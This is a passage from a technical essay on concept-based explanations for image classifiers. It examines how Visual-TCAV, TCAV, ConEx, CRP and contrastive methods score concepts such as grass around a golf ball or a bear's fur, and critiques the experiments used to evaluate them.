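1. For each of 500 photographs of a class, it groups similar feature maps and averages each group, which gives three to eight maps per photograph.
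2. It divides each averaged map into segments at three levels of detail, picks the one that best covers the strongest responses, and crops that rectangle from the photograph.
3. It factorises the crops' activations as CRAFT does, but tries different numbers of concepts and keeps the number that gives the most coherent groups.
4. It represents each concept by its 50 strongest crops, discards groups whose crops are too dissimilar, and can merge concepts whose vectors are nearly the same.

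This leaves four to twelve concepts per class. Each concept's vector is again a difference of means, with 500 random images for comparison, so Visual-TCAV can use the concept directly.

Bianchi and colleagues also found concepts that captured an object's surroundings. In a ResNet-50, fries were among the important concepts for "cheeseburger". In VGG-16, one concept for "traffic light" consisted of cars on the road, and another showed traffic lights hanging from cables. Both helped explain why VGG-16 had labelled an image of a volcano behind a city street "traffic light". If VGG-16 has feature maps that respond to the lawn around a golf ball, they should form their own group, and the image crops for that group should show grass.

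Bianchi and colleagues' method ignores areas where the feature maps respond weakly, although they describe these as areas the network doesn't use. A strong response need not influence the class, as with the people's faces in the dog photograph described earlier, so the importance of a grass concept found this way would still need to be measured separately.

Bianchi and colleagues used a matching game to test whether people can understand the concepts. Each of the 40 questions showed one crop and three groups of five crops, and the player picked the group with the same concept. Half of the questions used concepts from CRAFT. The 216 people in the analysis scored 94.91% on Activation-Based Concepts and 69.33% on CRAFT, with no significant difference between machine learning experts and others.

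Some of the gap probably comes from overlapping concepts. CRAFT ran with its default of ten concepts per class, and several were often alike, so players may have had to choose between two groups that showed the same thing. Merging similar concepts avoids this and makes the game easier. A high score means people can see what the crops have in common, but a network might still not use it.

Bianchi and colleagues tested whether the network uses these concepts by removing them from 5,000 photographs from ten classes. For each concept, they blacked out the places where its map exceeded the 95th percentile and measured the drop in the class's logit. Removing concepts that the method had ranked higher caused larger drops. CRAFT showed the same pattern, although removing its top concept caused a smaller drop on average. Blacking out any part of a picture can lower a logit, so the order of the drops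 is more informative than their size.

This test probably works better for compact concepts than for widespread ones. If the percentile is taken within each map, the patches cover about 5% of the picture. They could hide an entire golf ball, but only a tenth of a lawn that fills half the picture. Most of the grass would stay visible, so the drop would understate how much the grass mattered.

### A filter that may keep fur and discard grass

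ConEx uses the language model GPT-4o to propose visual attributes for each class as candidate concepts. A segmentation model called GroundedSAM then outlines each attribute where it detects it in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the photographs and passes a spatial coverage test. On ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

The coverage test compares the outlines of the concepts with the outline of the object that the class is named after. If $C$ is the area of the concepts and $O$ the area of the object, the coverage is

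$$\frac{|C \cap O|}{|C \cup O|}$$

This is the area they share, divided by the area they cover together. ConEx requires an average of at least 20%.

Suppose a bear fills 40% of a photograph and its visible fur fills 36%, all of it on the bear. The coverage is 36/40, or 90%, so fur passes easily. Suppose a golf ball fills 5% of another photograph and the grass around it fills 60%. The two areas don't overlap, so the coverage is zero and the grass fails, however much the network relies on it.

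It isn't entirely clear whether ConEx applies the test to each concept separately. Elisha and colleagues write that they discard concepts that fail, but their formula combines the outlines of all the concepts for a class. Their main example is the yellow beak of a hornbill, which alone would hardly cover 20% of the bird. If the test uses the combined area, including the grass still lowers the coverage. Outlines for the ball and the lawn together would fill 65% of the golf ball photograph, but only 5% of the photograph would overlap with the ball, giving a coverage of about 8%. Without the lawn, the coverage could be close to 100%.

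Under these definitions, ConEx should keep fur and discard grass, but this is an inference, because Elisha and colleagues don't report a result for golf balls, bears or grass. GPT-4o proposed "wavy fur" for the golden retriever, and the other attributes the researchers list for that breed and for two birds also describe the animals, not their surroundings. The researchers write that concepts tied to meaningful parts of an image may help keep "incidental background artifacts" out of explanations.

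Elisha and colleagues tried looser limits of 5% for occurrence and 10% for coverage, which let in more concepts but made the explanations less faithful. They attributed this to noisy concepts. Grass beside a golf ball would fail even the 10% coverage limit, so this result doesn't count against including grass. A better test would drop the coverage requirement, add "grass" to the proposals for "golf ball", and measure how much the logit changes when the lawn is replaced.

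## How a concept gets a score in one prediction

A concept vector for grass identifies the activations associated with grass, but it doesn't measure how much those activations added to the golf ball logit. TCAV and Visual-TCAV both combine the vector with gradients of the logit to get a score. TCAV gives one score for a whole class, while Visual-TCAV can also score a single photograph, as it did for the grass and the fur.

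### What TCAV counts

Kim and colleagues take the gradient of the logit with respect to the activations at a chosen layer. They multiply it by the concept vector $v$, scaled to length 1:

$$D(x) = \nabla S_c\big(A(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $A(x)$ stands for the activations of photograph $x$, and $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. $D(x)$ is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move slightly towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs in which this rate is positive:

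$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class photographs with } D(x) > 0}{\text{number of class photographs}}$$

The size of $D(x)$ doesn't affect the score. Suppose that in 180 of 200 golf ball photographs, $D(x)$ is 3 for "dimples" and 0.02 for "grass", and that both are negative in the other 20 (invented numbers). Both concepts then score 0.9, although the logit is 150 times as sensitive to dimples in those 180 photographs. De Santis and colleagues use the same two concepts to explain why they wanted a different measure. Kim and colleagues had noted that a score could take the size into account, but using only the sign makes scores easy to compare across a class.

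Adding the size would still not measure a contribution, because $D(x)$ doesn't include the amount of grass in the photograph. A photograph of a ball on a carpet counts towards the grass score if more grass would raise the logit, even though the photograph contains no grass. If the effect of fur on the bear logit has levelled off in a photograph, $D(x)$ is zero and the photograph doesn't count, however much the fur contributed.

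A ResNet-50's logit is a weighted sum of its last feature maps, so the gradient with respect to those maps is the same for every photograph. At that layer, the TCAV score for any one vector must be 0 or 1 and can't measure degrees.

### Where the network detects the concept

Visual-TCAV first makes a concept map, which shows where the network detects the concept, whatever class it predicts. It uses the pooled-CAV, which has one weight $p_k$ for each feature map $A^k$:

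$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k p_k A^k\right)$$

This is Grad-CAM's formula with concept weights in place of averaged gradients. The raw values have no fixed scale, so De Santis and colleagues compare them with the values for the example images and the random images. They compute a concept map for each example image and take its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. If ten of 196 cells have the value 2 and the rest are zero, the ordinary mean is about 0.1 and the contraharmonic mean is 2. The contraharmonic mean reflects how strong the response is where the concept appears, because the empty cells don't lower it.

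The median of these means over the example images gives an upper bound $u$. The random images give a lower bound $l$ in the same way. The scaled map is

$$\hat{M} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{M - l}{u - l}\right)\right)$$

With bounds of 1 and 5, a raw value of 3 becomes 0.5, and anything below 1 becomes zero. In a test on photographs stamped with letters, De Santis and colleagues also tried ordinary means for the bounds. With those bounds, the map for the letter "C" averaged 0.034 on photographs without a "C", about twelve times its average with contraharmonic means.

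The example photographs determine the weights, and they also affect the score through this scaling. Close-ups of sharp green blades of grass would probably produce a high upper bound, and the blurred fairway behind a golf ball might reach only half of it. Because the map later serves as a mask, the score for grass would then be half as large, even if the network relied heavily on the fairway.

Elisha and colleagues use a similar map in ConEx, but they divide it by the strongest response in the averaged concept examples and don't use other images to set a lower bound. A cell can therefore have a value above zero even if it responds no more than it would in a random picture.

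### Credit for each detector at each position

Next, Visual-TCAV applies Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels. The path starts with feature maps full of zeros and ends with the real ones:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij}^k = A_{ij}^k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, d\alpha$$

This gives one credit for each feature map at each position. By completeness, the credits add up to the logit for the photograph minus the logit for the all-zero feature maps. Unlike a heatmap, Visual-TCAV applies the concept's weights to the credits at each position before combining them, so it can give dimples and roundness different scores in the same cell.

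De Santis and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on the all-zero baseline by replacing it first with the average feature maps of random images and then with random noise. They used five concepts, such as "striped" for zebras and "brass" for French horns, with 200 photographs each. On VGG-16, the scores changed by an average of 0.009 with the first replacement and 0.023 with the second, and the order of the photographs by score stayed almost the same. In the deepest of the seven layers tested, the noise baseline changed scores by an average of 0.047 across three networks. A change of that size is small for a concept that nearly defines its class, as these five do, but it could be a substantial part of a low score for grass.

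The number of points on the path matters much less. With 50 points instead of 300, VGG-16's scores changed by 0.0006 on average, and the computation for one concept took about three and a half minutes instead of 16.

The credits are on the same scale as logits, which have no fixed maximum. To make them easier to read, De Santis and colleagues first set negative credits to zero, at least for networks with more than two classes. They then rescale the rise in each class's logit from the baseline, so that the smallest rise becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. Finally, they scale each class's positive credits to add up to its rescaled rise.

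Suppose the logit rises by 12 for "golf ball" and 9 for "ping-pong ball", and falls by 3 for the lowest class. The rescaled changes are 1, 0.8 and 0. If the positive credits for "golf ball" total 20 and the negative credits total −8, the software drops the negative credits and divides the positive ones by 20.

A score of 0.3 is then 30% of the positive credit, or 6 points, which is half of the actual rise of 12. De Santis and colleagues write that the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit when a ResNet-50 variant mistook an ox for a dalmatian, but by their formula it accounted for more than half of the positive credit. The positive credits of the class with the largest rise always add up to 1, so you also can't tell from the scores whether the network recognised the ball clearly or only just.

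### Adding up the score

The last ingredient is the set of concept weights. The software sets negative weights to zero and divides the others by the largest, giving $\hat{p}_k$. The invented weights for grass blades, green surfaces, sky and dog faces in the previous section, 1.7, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, become 1, 0.59, 0.24 and 0. The concept attribution is

$$a = \sum_{i,j} \hat{M}_{ij} \sum_k \hat{p}_k\, \mathrm{IG}_{ij}^{k,\text{norm}}$$

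where $\mathrm{IG}^{k,\text{norm}}$ is the rescaled credit. Each credit counts in proportion to its feature map's weight for the concept and the strength of the concept map at that position.

The table uses an invented golf ball photograph in which only four cells and three detectors receive credit. One cell is on the ball and the other three are on the grass. Each concept's mask is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere.

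| | Credit | Weight for dimples | Weight for spherical | Weight for grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimple detector, ball cell | 0.35 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sphere detector, ball cell | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass detector, three grass cells | 3 × 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concept's score | | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

For dimples, the sum is 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.42. For spherical, it is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.49.

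A heatmap of the same credits would give the ball cell 0.70 and each grass cell 0.10, so the grass would have only 14% of the peak brightness. The method adds up the three grass cells, which gives the grass a score of 0.30. Adding up the cells is the method's main advantage over a heatmap when evidence is spread thinly over a large area.

"Spherical" gets a higher score than "dimples", even though the two detectors received equal credit. The difference comes entirely from the concept vectors, since "spherical" receives 40% of the dimple detector's credit and "dimples" receives only 20% of the sphere detector's. If the example photographs for "spherical" had included fewer golf balls, its weight for the dimple detector might have been 0.1, which would lower its score to 0.385, below that of "dimples". A small difference between two overlapping concepts may reflect the choice of example photographs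 more than the network.

### Why the scores add up to 1.21

The three scores total 1.21, more than the 1.00 of credit available, because part of the ball's credit counts towards both dimples and spherical. De Santis and colleagues don't assume that scores are additive, since concepts can overlap or one can include another. The score of 0.30 for grass is therefore not a 30% share of a total divided among the three concepts.

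Overlap can also lead an analyst to overlook a concept. Grass has a score of 0.30, even though the scores for dimples and spherical add up to 0.91. An analyst who saw only those two scores might think that at most 0.09 was left for everything else. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't verify whether the tested concepts cover everything the network has learned.

The analyst could avoid the double counting by going back to the individual credits and, for each detector at each position, using only the largest of the concepts' weights after multiplying each by its mask. In the example, dimples and spherical together would cover 0.70 of the credit, leaving 0.30 unexplained. The result would still depend on the quality of the vectors, but it would show that something other than the ball was involved.

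### A positive score for a meaningless concept

Suppose the grass vector also has a weight of 0.3 for the sphere detector, perhaps because some of the example photographs showed balls on lawns, and the grass mask is 0.5 at the ball. The ball then adds

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.0525$$

to the grass score. If the ball were on a carpet that contributed nothing, its two credits would be scaled up to 0.5 each, and grass would get a score of 0.075 in a photograph without any grass. The mask, the weights and the credits are never negative, so nothing can cancel this false credit.

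Even a "concept" made of random photographs would usually get a positive score. The average activations of two random sets differ only slightly, but dividing by the largest weight scales the biggest chance difference up to 1. The mask's upper and lower bounds would also be close together, so a small difference in response could change a cell from 0 to 1.

The analyst therefore needs to compare a concept's score with the scores of random concepts. The analyst could draw 30 random images, treat them as a concept, score the same photograph and repeat this 100 times. If 95 of the random concepts scored below 0.08, a score of 0.30 for grass would be well above chance, but 0.07 would not. The comparison matters more for grass than for the bear's fur, because grass may score close to random concepts.

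TCAV's neutral value is 0.5, because a random direction should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it. Visual-TCAV's neutral value depends on the network, the layer and the photograph, so the analyst has to measure it.

De Santis and colleagues don't report such a comparison for their own scores. They apply a significance test only to the TCAV scores they computed alongside their own. In their closest experiment, mixing random images into the concept examples raised the scores slightly, which they attribute to credit from the background, including noise from Integrated Gradients. They also report that the mask's upper bound fell slightly. These results make it unlikely that a fully random concept would score zero, although the experiment didn't include one.

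A grass score well above chance could still come from green surfaces or open sky. The analyst could check this by scoring "hedge" and "green carpet" on the same photograph, and "grass" on golf balls photographed indoors.

### Averages over 200 photographs

De Santis and colleagues also average the score over 200 photographs of a class to measure a concept's general importance. They can use any photograph of a golf ball to score dimples, but when a concept appears in only some photographs of a class, they use only those that contain it. For example, they score pews on photographs of church interiors and steeples on photographs of exteriors.

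Averaging only over photographs that show the concept makes the result independent of how often the concept appears. If grass scored 0.30 in the 60 photographs that showed it and zero in the other 140, the restricted average would be 0.30 and the average over all 200 would be 0.09. The restricted average measures how much grass matters when it is present, while the average over all 200 also reflects how common grass is and is therefore more useful for estimating how much the network depends on grass across the whole class.

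Leaving out photographs without grass also removes a check on the score. Any grass score in those photographs would be false, so they could help us judge how much of the 0.30 to trust. The average doesn't show how scores vary between photographs. Grass might score 0.30 in all 60, or 0.60 in the half where the ball is tiny and zero in the rest.

### Scores in earlier and later layers

De Santis and colleagues plot scores for the last seven convolutional layers of each network. They show the golf ball and bear results, including the scores for grass and fur, in charts and give no exact values in the text.

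Scores generally rise towards the last layer, where feature maps are more specific to particular classes. The concepts "dimples" and "spherical" are exceptions. De Santis and colleagues found that in some networks, these concepts affected golf ball predictions more in earlier layers. This may be because later layers combine dimples and roundness into detectors for whole balls, which don't closely match the example photographs for either concept.

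The same could happen to grass or fur, so a low score in the last layer doesn't mean the network made little use of the concept. Earlier layers also give finer concept maps, because each cell draws on a smaller part of the picture. But they can't represent every concept, and "car", for instance, was hard to recognise there.

Scores from different layers describe the same evidence at different stages, so it makes no sense to add them. Comparing them is also difficult because of how the method handles negative credits. One layer might have 20 in positive credit and −8 in negative credit, and another 100 and −88. Both correspond to a rise of 12, and the method scales the positive credits in each layer to sum to 1. A detector with 6 points of credit would score 0.30 in the first layer and 0.06 in the second.

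### Scoring one channel at a time

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), by Achtibat and colleagues, scores single channels instead of a direction across many channels. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit backwards through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

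Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of input $i$ times its weight, and $z_j$ is the sum of $z_{ij}$ over all inputs. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

CRP does the same but sets the relevance of all channels except the chosen ones to zero at a given layer. This produces a pixel heatmap for the chosen channels alone, and its sum is those channels' share of the logit. If LRP gave the same credits as in the table, the dimple, sphere and grass channels would get 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which add up to 1 without double counting.

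The software finds the pictures in which a channel was most relevant to the class, and a person looks at them and names the channel, so no one has to collect photographs of grass or fur beforehand. Achtibat and colleagues identified channel 274 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer with fur. The layer used to make the published bear maps therefore still contains at least some information about fur.

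Another channel in the same layer responds to an animal on a branch. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, CRP traced this channel's relevance back to earlier channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. The same tracing could help with the golf ball if VGG-16 has a channel for a white ball on grass. Even if all the relevance appears at the ball in the last layer, tracing it back could show how much came through earlier grass channels.

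The additive scores depend on treating each channel as one concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this simplification in most of their experiments, but they expect that, in general, sets of channels encode concepts. They found four channels that all responded to buttons or keys. In a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. In one of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. A single Visual-TCAV vector for "buttons" would probably combine these channels, and the method would discard their negative credits.

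A channel can also have high relevance without being necessary for the prediction. In a photograph of a safe, Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that responded to a watermark. They switched off the 20 channels most relevant in the watermark region and concluded that these had helped the prediction but weren't decisive, because the network could also use other features.

ConEx combines the two approaches. It uses Visual-TCAV's kind of weights and mask, but replaces Integrated Gradients with LRP. To decide how strongly each concept appears in the final heatmap, Elisha and colleagues also zero the regions where the concept's mask is above average and measure the relative drop in the class's probability. This is closer to a direct test, but the drop may understate a weaker concept. Suppose the golf ball logit is 10 points above that of its only serious rival, and removing the grass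 halves this lead. The probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%, so grass would get a weight of less than 0.01.

### Evidence for one class over another

A concept can support the predicted class and still not help to distinguish it from a similar class. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore score each concept's effect on the difference between two logits:

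$$M_{a,b} = S_a - S_b$$

Here $a$ is the class to explain and $b$ is its rival. CRAFT's matrix factorisation finds ten concepts per class. Integrated Gradients is then applied to the amount of each concept in a picture, with zero as the baseline. A positive score means the concept favours $a$, and a negative score means it favours $b$.

The table uses invented effects to compare "golf ball" with "ping-pong ball".

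| Concept | Effect on "golf ball" | Effect on "ping-pong ball" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Dimples | +4 | −1 | +5 |
| Grass | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The concept "spherical" has the largest effect on the golf ball logit but doesn't help the network choose between the two balls, while grass does. Fur could account for much of the bear logit but also raise the logits of other furry animals, so it would do little to distinguish a bear from a large dog.

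Visser and colleagues found a case like this in a ResNet-50 that distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds. One concept was important for "beagle" overall but had little effect on the choice between the two breeds. Another, found in photographs of beagles, shifted the prediction towards the foxhound. Many of the important concepts raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. When beagles were compared with Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confused with beagles less often, more of the concepts shifted the prediction towards the beagle.

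They tested the scores on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations. This shifted the logit difference further in the expected direction than removing two random concepts did. For concepts that favoured the rival, the contrastive ranking also did clearly better than a ranking by general importance.

Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because the ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately. They also took the concepts from photographs of the class being explained, so a feature found only in foxhounds might be missing from the list, even if its absence helped the network recognise a beagle.

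Visual-TCAV allows a rougher comparison, because it scores each concept for the network's top three classes. In the photograph of the church interior, arches had similar scores for "vault" and "altar", so they did little to distinguish the two classes. But subtracting one class's score from another's wouldn't give a contrastive score, because the method scales each class separately and removes the negative credits first.

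### Positive evidence and vision transformers

Visual-TCAV drops negative credits, so it can't show that grass counted against a class, and it can overstate how much grass supported one. If grass added 4 to the golf ball logit at the bottom of the picture and subtracted 4 at the top, its net contribution would be zero, but the score would include only the positive 4. For networks with two classes, the method uses the negative credits as evidence for the other class.

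The mask causes a different problem in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and represent each one as a list of numbers called a token. A step called self-attention mixes information among all the tokens, so a token at a grass position can contain information about the ball, and tokens elsewhere can contain information about the grass. Multiplying by a grass mask might then count evidence from the ball and miss some of the evidence from the grass. Cells in VGG-16 can also mix information about the ball and the grass around it, but only within their receptive fields.

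De Santis and colleagues leave vision transformers to later work for this reason. Elisha and colleagues also consider locating concepts in these networks an unsolved problem and limit their localised explanations to convolutional networks. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) proposes tracing each token back to the pixels that produced its values, instead of relying on its position. A version of Visual-TCAV for transformers could use those pixels to build its mask, but someone would first have to show that the tracing is accurate for widespread concepts such as grass.

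## Tests in which the right answer is known

No one has a known right answer for the golf ball and bear photographs to check the heatmaps or concept scores against, so researchers have trained networks on altered pictures that let them find out what a network relies on without using an explanation. They then check whether the explanation agrees with what they found, and sometimes whether people who see it reach the right conclusion.

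### What people conclude from a heatmap

Kim and colleagues ran an early test of this kind when they introduced TCAV. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of showing a random word instead, such as "rabbit". They then tested the networks on pictures without captions and concluded that a network had relied on the object if its accuracy stayed high.

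By this measure, all four networks recognised cabs mainly by the cab itself. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, so the networks were relying more on the cucumber. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

People could not reliably tell from saliency maps whether a network relied more on the object or the caption. Fifty people, recruited through a website for small paid tasks, looked at maps from either the network with no noise or the one with 100% noise. The maps came from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of a photograph. For each class and type of map, participants saw four pictures with their maps and rated the importance of the object and the caption on a ten-point scale. They identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very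 confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

This is a poor result for the maps, because the caption and the object are in different parts of the picture, and a heatmap should be able to show them separately. But Kim and colleagues didn't show the participants any TCAV scores, so we don't know how well people would have understood those. The accuracy test is also imperfect, because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption might still rely on one when it is there.

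*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. The researchers trained VGG-16 further on PASCAL VOC photographs and asked 64 people with a technical background whether it would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new pictures. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation.

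People who saw the maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, and those who didn't, 55.1%. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have been right 71% of the time, because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, including four where it was wrong.

The participants also listed features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of these were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, compared with 54.6% without maps. For the horse pictures, people with maps mentioned the legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and the background and colour less often, than people without maps.

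Someone who sees a heatmap may therefore be less likely to think of the grass around a golf ball. Fur is different because Alqaraawi and colleagues counted it among the features a map could highlight. They didn't establish whether the network used the background, so the people who mentioned it less often may have been right. Maps can also draw attention to surroundings. In one of the study's examples, the map for a train highlighted the rails.

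### Letters on taxis, cucumbers and zebras

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV with a design similar to the caption experiment. They stamped photographs of three classes with a letter in a coloured square, at a random position and size. They made five versions of the training set, with letters on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the photographs, and trained a small network on each. The networks had six convolutional layers followed by global average pooling.

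To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on 200 photographs per class with the wrong letter.

| Class | Letter in training | Letter in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | T | Z |
| Cucumber | C | T |
| Zebra | Z | C |

If a network still labels a picture of a cucumber captioned "T" as "cucumber", it relies more on the cucumber than on the letter, and if it answers "taxi", it relies more on the letter. This is a stricter test than leaving the caption out, because the letter suggests a wrong answer. The percentage of correct answers is an approximate ground truth for which cue the network tends to rely on more, but it doesn't measure how much each cue adds to the logit.

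De Santis and colleagues computed concept scores for the objects and the letters on the same test photographs, at the last convolutional layer. Accuracy fell as the share of stamped training photographs increased, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis. The score for "cucumber" also fell, while the score for "T" rose. The scores for "zebra" and "C" were also consistent with the accuracy.

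The letter "Z" was an exception, because the networks hardly learned it. The network trained with letters on every photograph labelled any picture without a "C" or a "T" as "zebra", whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV gave the "Z" a score of nearly zero, although the training set alone would suggest that the letter mattered a lot. The Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients heatmaps did not pick out the "Z" and coloured the whole picture instead.

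So on this cue the concept scores had no advantage over the heatmaps. Neither method identified the real reason for the prediction, which was that two letters were missing. A concept score depends on the network detecting something in the photograph, so it can't measure the effect of a missing letter. The researchers learned about the missing letters from the network's answers.

The "Z" also makes the taxi results less informative. Accuracy for taxis stayed high in every network except the one trained with letters on all photographs. But the wrong letter on the taxis was the "Z", which had little effect on the networks' predictions. The high accuracy therefore shows that these networks could recognise a taxi, but not that they would still have classified the photographs as taxis if the letter had been a "C".

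De Santis and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the five networks. In all the networks trained with letters, the scores were high for both the objects and the letters, even though the networks' accuracy differed a lot. The researchers attribute this to TCAV using only the sign of the gradient. The design of the networks may have made the problem worse. If only one fully connected layer follows the pooling, as in ResNet-50, a TCAV score at the last convolutional layer can only be 0 or 1.

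The same design makes the test easier for Visual-TCAV than a test on VGG-16 would be. Because only one layer follows the pooling, Integrated Gradients credits each value in the last feature maps with exactly what it contributed to the output, whereas in VGG-16 the credits depend on the path from the baseline.

### GPT-5 as the reader

De Santis and colleagues then tested whether the explanations lead a reader to the right conclusion. Their reader was GPT-5, a language model that also accepts images. They used 60 photographs of taxis and cucumbers and two of the networks, one trained without letters and one trained with letters on every photograph. The right answer was the object for the first network and the letter for the second. This gave 120 judgements for each of the three methods.

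GPT-5 had to choose the object or the letter, or answer that it couldn't tell, which counted as wrong.

| | Correct, cucumbers | Correct, taxis | Correct, overall | Couldn't tell, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.67% | 100% | 98.33% | 0.83% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.00% | 83.33% | 71.67% | 15.00% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.67% | 80.00% | 65.83% | 0% |

The large gap may partly reflect differences in the information GPT-5 got for each method. For Visual-TCAV, it got one explanation for the object and one for the letter, each with a heatmap, example images and the concept's score for each class. GPT-5 could therefore get the answer right just by picking the concept with the higher score. For the other two methods, it got a single map and had to judge from the colours whether the object or the letter mattered more.

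The 98.33% therefore shows that the scores ranked the two concepts correctly and that GPT-5 could read them, but not that the heatmaps contained less information. In a network with global average pooling, you can sum a class-activation map over the letter's square and over the object, then compare the two sums. Given those sums, GPT-5 might have done much better with Grad-CAM. It could also have been shown Visual-TCAV's maps without the scores.

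Part of Grad-CAM's deficit comes from the rule for undecided answers. GPT-5 gave an answer for 102 of the 120 Grad-CAM maps, and 86 of those answers (84%) were right. For someone checking a network, "I can't tell" is less harmful than a wrong answer. GPT-5 gave an answer for all 120 Integrated Gradients maps, so the rule made no difference there, and 41 of those answers were wrong.

De Santis and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for both overall comparisons. These p-values treat the judgements as independent, although they all come from the same two networks and the same reader, GPT-5. Another pair of networks could give a different gap. People might also read the maps differently, although the earlier result of 52% doesn't suggest they would do much better.

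The test also doesn't cover the problem with the grass. The question was which of two cues mattered more to a network with one dominant cue, whereas the grass was supposedly a weaker cue that contributed alongside the ball. A reader could correctly answer "the ball" and still not know that the grass mattered. The networks trained with letters on 25%, 50% or 75% of the photographs might have been more suitable, since some of them used both cues, but their right answers are less clear, and the letter is still a compact cue, unlike a lawn.

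### Removing a concept from the feature maps

The letter experiments used small networks trained for the purpose. To test Visual-TCAV on larger ones, including VGG-16, De Santis and colleagues removed concepts from the last layer's feature maps and measured how far the logit fell. They did this for 49 concept-class pairs, with 200 photographs for each.

At each position, the feature maps give a list of numbers $F$, one for each map. The amount of the concept at that position is

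$$\alpha = \frac{F \cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}$$

where $p$ is the pooled-CAV. The average of $\alpha$ over random images, called $\beta$, serves as the normal level. The method removes only what exceeds it:

$$F(t) = F - t\,\max(0,\ \alpha - \beta)\,p$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1 in ten steps, the concept gradually disappears. At each step, the network computes the logit from the changed feature maps.

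Suppose there are only two feature maps, with concept weights of 2 and 1, and their values at some position are 3 and 4. Then $\alpha$ is (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2. If the normal level is 0.5, the excess is 1.5, so full removal subtracts 3 from the first value and 1.5 from the second, leaving 0 and 2.5. The second feature map keeps most of its response because it is less closely tied to the concept.

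If the concept scores are right, removing a high-scoring concept should lower the logit more than removing a low-scoring one. The table gives the averages for VGG-16, with each class's concepts ranked by score. The last column is the second column minus the third.

| Rank by score | Average logit during removal | Average height above the final logit | Logit after full removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.68 | 1.50 | 8.18 |
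| Second | 10.32 | 0.91 | 9.41 |
| Third | 10.75 | 0.46 | 10.29 |

If the logit falls in roughly a straight line, all three rows imply a starting value of about 11.2. Removing the top concept then lowers the logit by about 27%, the second by 16% and the third by 8%. For VGG-16, the order of the effects matched the order of the scores in every class. For InceptionV3, another convolutional network, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.75.

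This agreement is the best evidence that Visual-TCAV's scores reflect something about VGG-16 itself. The scores come from gradients along an artificial path, while the removal test runs the network on the changed feature maps and records the result. Because VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, the two could easily have disagreed.

It also suggests that lower-ranked concepts can have a real effect in VGG-16, which is encouraging for a concept such as grass. In a variant of ResNet-50, though, the third-ranked concepts had almost no effect, with an average height above the final logit of 0.02, compared with 4.23 for the top concept. A low-ranked concept can therefore contribute modestly or hardly at all, depending on the network.

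De Santis and colleagues plot the results for individual pairs as curves and give numbers only for the averages, so there is no number for grass or fur to compare with their scores. Even a number for grass would be an average over many golf balls, not a result for the published photograph.

The main weakness of the experiment is that it uses the same pooled-CAV for both the score and the removal. Suppose the vector for grass also includes sky and green surfaces, as vectors made from ordinary photographs tend to. Both the score and the removal then cover all three. The logit falls as predicted, and the test appears to confirm that grass matters, even if the network relied only on green surfaces. The test can show that a direction matters to the network, but not that the direction represents the concept it is labeled with.

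The experiment also doesn't include a comparison with meaningless directions. Removing a large component from the feature maps might lower the logit whatever the component represents. The researchers could have checked this by building vectors from random photographs and removing equally large components along them. Without that check, the order of the effects is more convincing than their size. But removing a strongly present concept also takes out a larger component, which could account for some of the agreement.

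De Santis and colleagues also report the experiment in reverse, adding the concept back step by step. They point out that this follows the same curve in the opposite direction, so it isn't additional evidence.

A researcher would also need to change the photograph to test whether the direction is correctly named "grass". If replacing the lawn lowered the golf ball logit about as much as removing the direction did, the direction would probably represent the lawn.

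### A dog that matters more or less

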